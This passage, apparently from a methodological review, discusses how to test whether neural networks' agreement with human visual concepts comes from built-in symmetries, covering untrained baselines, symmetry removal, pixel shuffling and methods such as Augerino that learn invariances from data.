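The difference between a network's scores before and after training measures what training added to that design, not what training could have supplied without it. Suppose a convolutional network's score rises from 0.35 to 0.40 during training, and a transformer's rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The difference is 0.05 for the convolutional network and 0.30 for the transformer, although both end with the same agreement and may have learned the same things. The convolutional network's design already provided some of what it could have learned from the data, and subtraction counts that part as the design's contribution.

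A more careful version fits one regression to the trained and untrained features together and measures how much the trained ones improve the prediction. This detects when training replaced useful random features with different ones that predict equally well, which subtraction would miss.

The baseline also depends on technical choices. Kazemian and colleagues raised it by making the last layer much wider, and the advantage Leutenegger found for untrained networks at V1 mostly disappeared when the brain data were normalised differently. Researchers should therefore use the same width, readout and brain data processing for trained and untrained networks, and check whether the difference between them survives reasonable changes to each of these choices.

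### Removing a symmetry or imposing a wrong one

Removing a symmetry from a network's design shows whether the network can still learn the same concept. Ideally, the networks with and without the symmetry would have the same training data and accuracy. Otherwise, their concepts might differ only because one network is worse at the task.

It is hard to match two networks on both training data and accuracy. With the same data, the less structured network is usually less accurate. The usual remedies are more data or augmentation, but augmentation puts the designer's symmetry back. It is better to run one comparison at equal data and another at equal accuracy, and see whether they agree. Gruver and colleagues ran the second kind and found that convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy had similar shift errors.

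If the less structured network still agrees with people, the removed symmetry wasn't necessary for the agreement. Disagreement is less informative, because the concept may depend on that symmetry or the network may have needed more examples. Li, Zhang and Arora's theorem gives a reason to expect fully connected networks to need more examples.

Removing a symmetry also makes a network more flexible, which can affect its concepts whichever symmetry was removed. Imposing a wrong symmetry of about the same size helps separate this effect from that of the particular symmetry. Suppose one network has built-in shift symmetry and another has an equally restrictive symmetry that mixes unrelated pixels. If both agree with people equally well, the agreement doesn't depend on shifts in particular. If only the first agrees with people, its particular symmetry matters.

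The duck case shows why researchers must check which kind of wrong symmetry they have imposed. An incorrect symmetry makes some right answers impossible, so failure is guaranteed and is no evidence of what the network could have learned. An extrinsic symmetry leaves the right answers possible, so success and failure are both informative. Neither kind of test can show that the right symmetry is a property of the world, because human labels usually determine which symmetry counts as right.

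### Shuffling pixels and changing the pictures

Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way destroys the spatial layout but no information, since anyone who knows the shuffle can undo it. If agreement drops after the shuffle, this shows that the network relied on its built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, as Kazemian and colleagues' untrained networks did.

A shuffle affects several assumptions at once. In a patch transformer, for example, it also makes weight sharing useless. A lower score after the shuffle doesn't show that locality is a human invention, because the layout is also a real property of the scene the camera recorded.

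Varying the training images tests whether they help a network agree with human concepts, which we can't tell from its architecture. Hermann and colleagues made a network prefer shape to texture by changing only its data augmentation and training length, so that preference can't have come from the architecture alone.

If a concept appears in networks trained on ImageNet, on a child's headcam video and on footage from an unattended camera, the habits of photographers can't explain it. But someone still decided where to point or mount each camera, and the sources may share similar choices. Astronomers had cropped even the galaxy pictures that Borrell and colleagues used. Comparing networks trained on different sources can therefore rule out particular human choices, but not all of them.

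### Networks that learn their own symmetry

The most direct way to avoid having the designer choose the symmetry is to learn it during training. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) notes that most methods still assume explicit knowledge of the symmetry group.

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced a method called Augerino that learns how much invariance a task allows. For rotation, it works as follows:

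1. The network has one extra adjustable number, θ, which sets the largest turn.
2. For each picture, the method draws several angles between −θ and θ and turns copies of the picture by those angles.
3. The network processes the copies, and the average of its outputs is the prediction.
4. Training adjusts θ together with the weights, to reduce the prediction error minus a small reward for a larger θ.

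With θ = 0 the network has no added invariance, and with θ = 180 degrees it averages over every orientation. The full method has six such numbers: two for the directions of shift, one for rotation, two for the directions of scaling, and one for shearing.

Benton and colleagues tested Augerino on tasks that call for different amounts of invariance. On digits turned by random angles, it learned to average over all rotations and classified 98.9% of the test digits correctly. In another task, the label depended on which of two video-game characters a picture showed and on whether the character was upright or upside down, with a tilt of at most 45 degrees in either case. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees either way, the most it could turn a picture without confusing upright with upside down. When the task was to name the angle of a turned face, it learned a range close to zero. A network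 with built-in rotation invariance failed on the last two tasks.

So this method can learn a limited tolerance like the one people have, which an exact symmetry rules out. On CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs, it reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for a standard set of augmentations and 90.6% for none.

The designer still has some influence here, though less, through the reward for a larger θ. Augerino needs this reward because the data alone do little to make the network invariant. In the task with the two characters, every range up to 45 degrees fits the training labels equally well, so the reward makes θ grow to the largest range consistent with the labels. Benton and colleagues show that the reward's exact strength hardly matters. Its direction does matter, because with a reward for a small θ, Augerino would have found no invariance.

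Designers also choose the list of transformations, and the network in these tests was convolutional. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) presents AugNet, a successor that can learn a wider range of invariances. AugNet also needs a suitable reward, and it missed the correct angle when trained with Augerino's. Another limit of Augerino is that it uses the same range for every input. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) describes a method that learns a separate range for each category. This is closer to people, who tolerate inversion in houses better than in faces, but it relies even more on human categories.

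Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, do without the list. They gave their method small crops of handwritten digits as lists of pixels, all shuffled in the same way. The method was not told the original order, so it had to discover what a "shift" is. It learned a filter and a transformation of the whole pixel list, then applied the transformation repeatedly, using the filter after each repetition to produce a grid of outputs. Training favoured outputs that had the same statistics at every point of the grid, overlapped as little as possible between points, and carried as much information as possible overall.

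The result was a recognisable digit, though it could be mirrored or have its axes swapped. For crops 15 pixels wide, the correlation between the recovered and original pictures was 0.995, compared with 0.790 for the best earlier method tested. For crops 27 pixels wide, the correlations were 0.947 and 0.702. This is good evidence that the data contains the spatial arrangement of the pixels, and that a designer doesn't need to give it to the learner.

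The method does assume that some such arrangement exists. When Efe and Ozakin removed the requirement for either equal statistics or little overlap, the method failed to recover simulated signals. They also cropped the digits at random positions to ensure that shifts were a symmetry of the data. They warn that if the assumptions hold only partly, the method may distort the signal to fit them.

They also applied it to recordings from 110 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse looked at stripes in six orientations. Without information about which stripes the mouse had seen, the method arranged the recordings around a circle in roughly the right order. The arrangement's correlation with the true orientations was 0.851, against 0.551 for the better of two standard methods. For this test, the researchers had limited the method to signals that a position on a circle can describe, which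 suits orientations.

*Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (October 2026) still tested its method on synthetic data and simulated physics, where researchers can compare the symmetries it finds with the known ones. It cautioned that conclusions from real data must allow for modelling assumptions, noise and misspecification. For a concept such as "tree", researchers have only people's own judgements to compare against, so they would have to check whether methods with different assumptions find the same symmetry.
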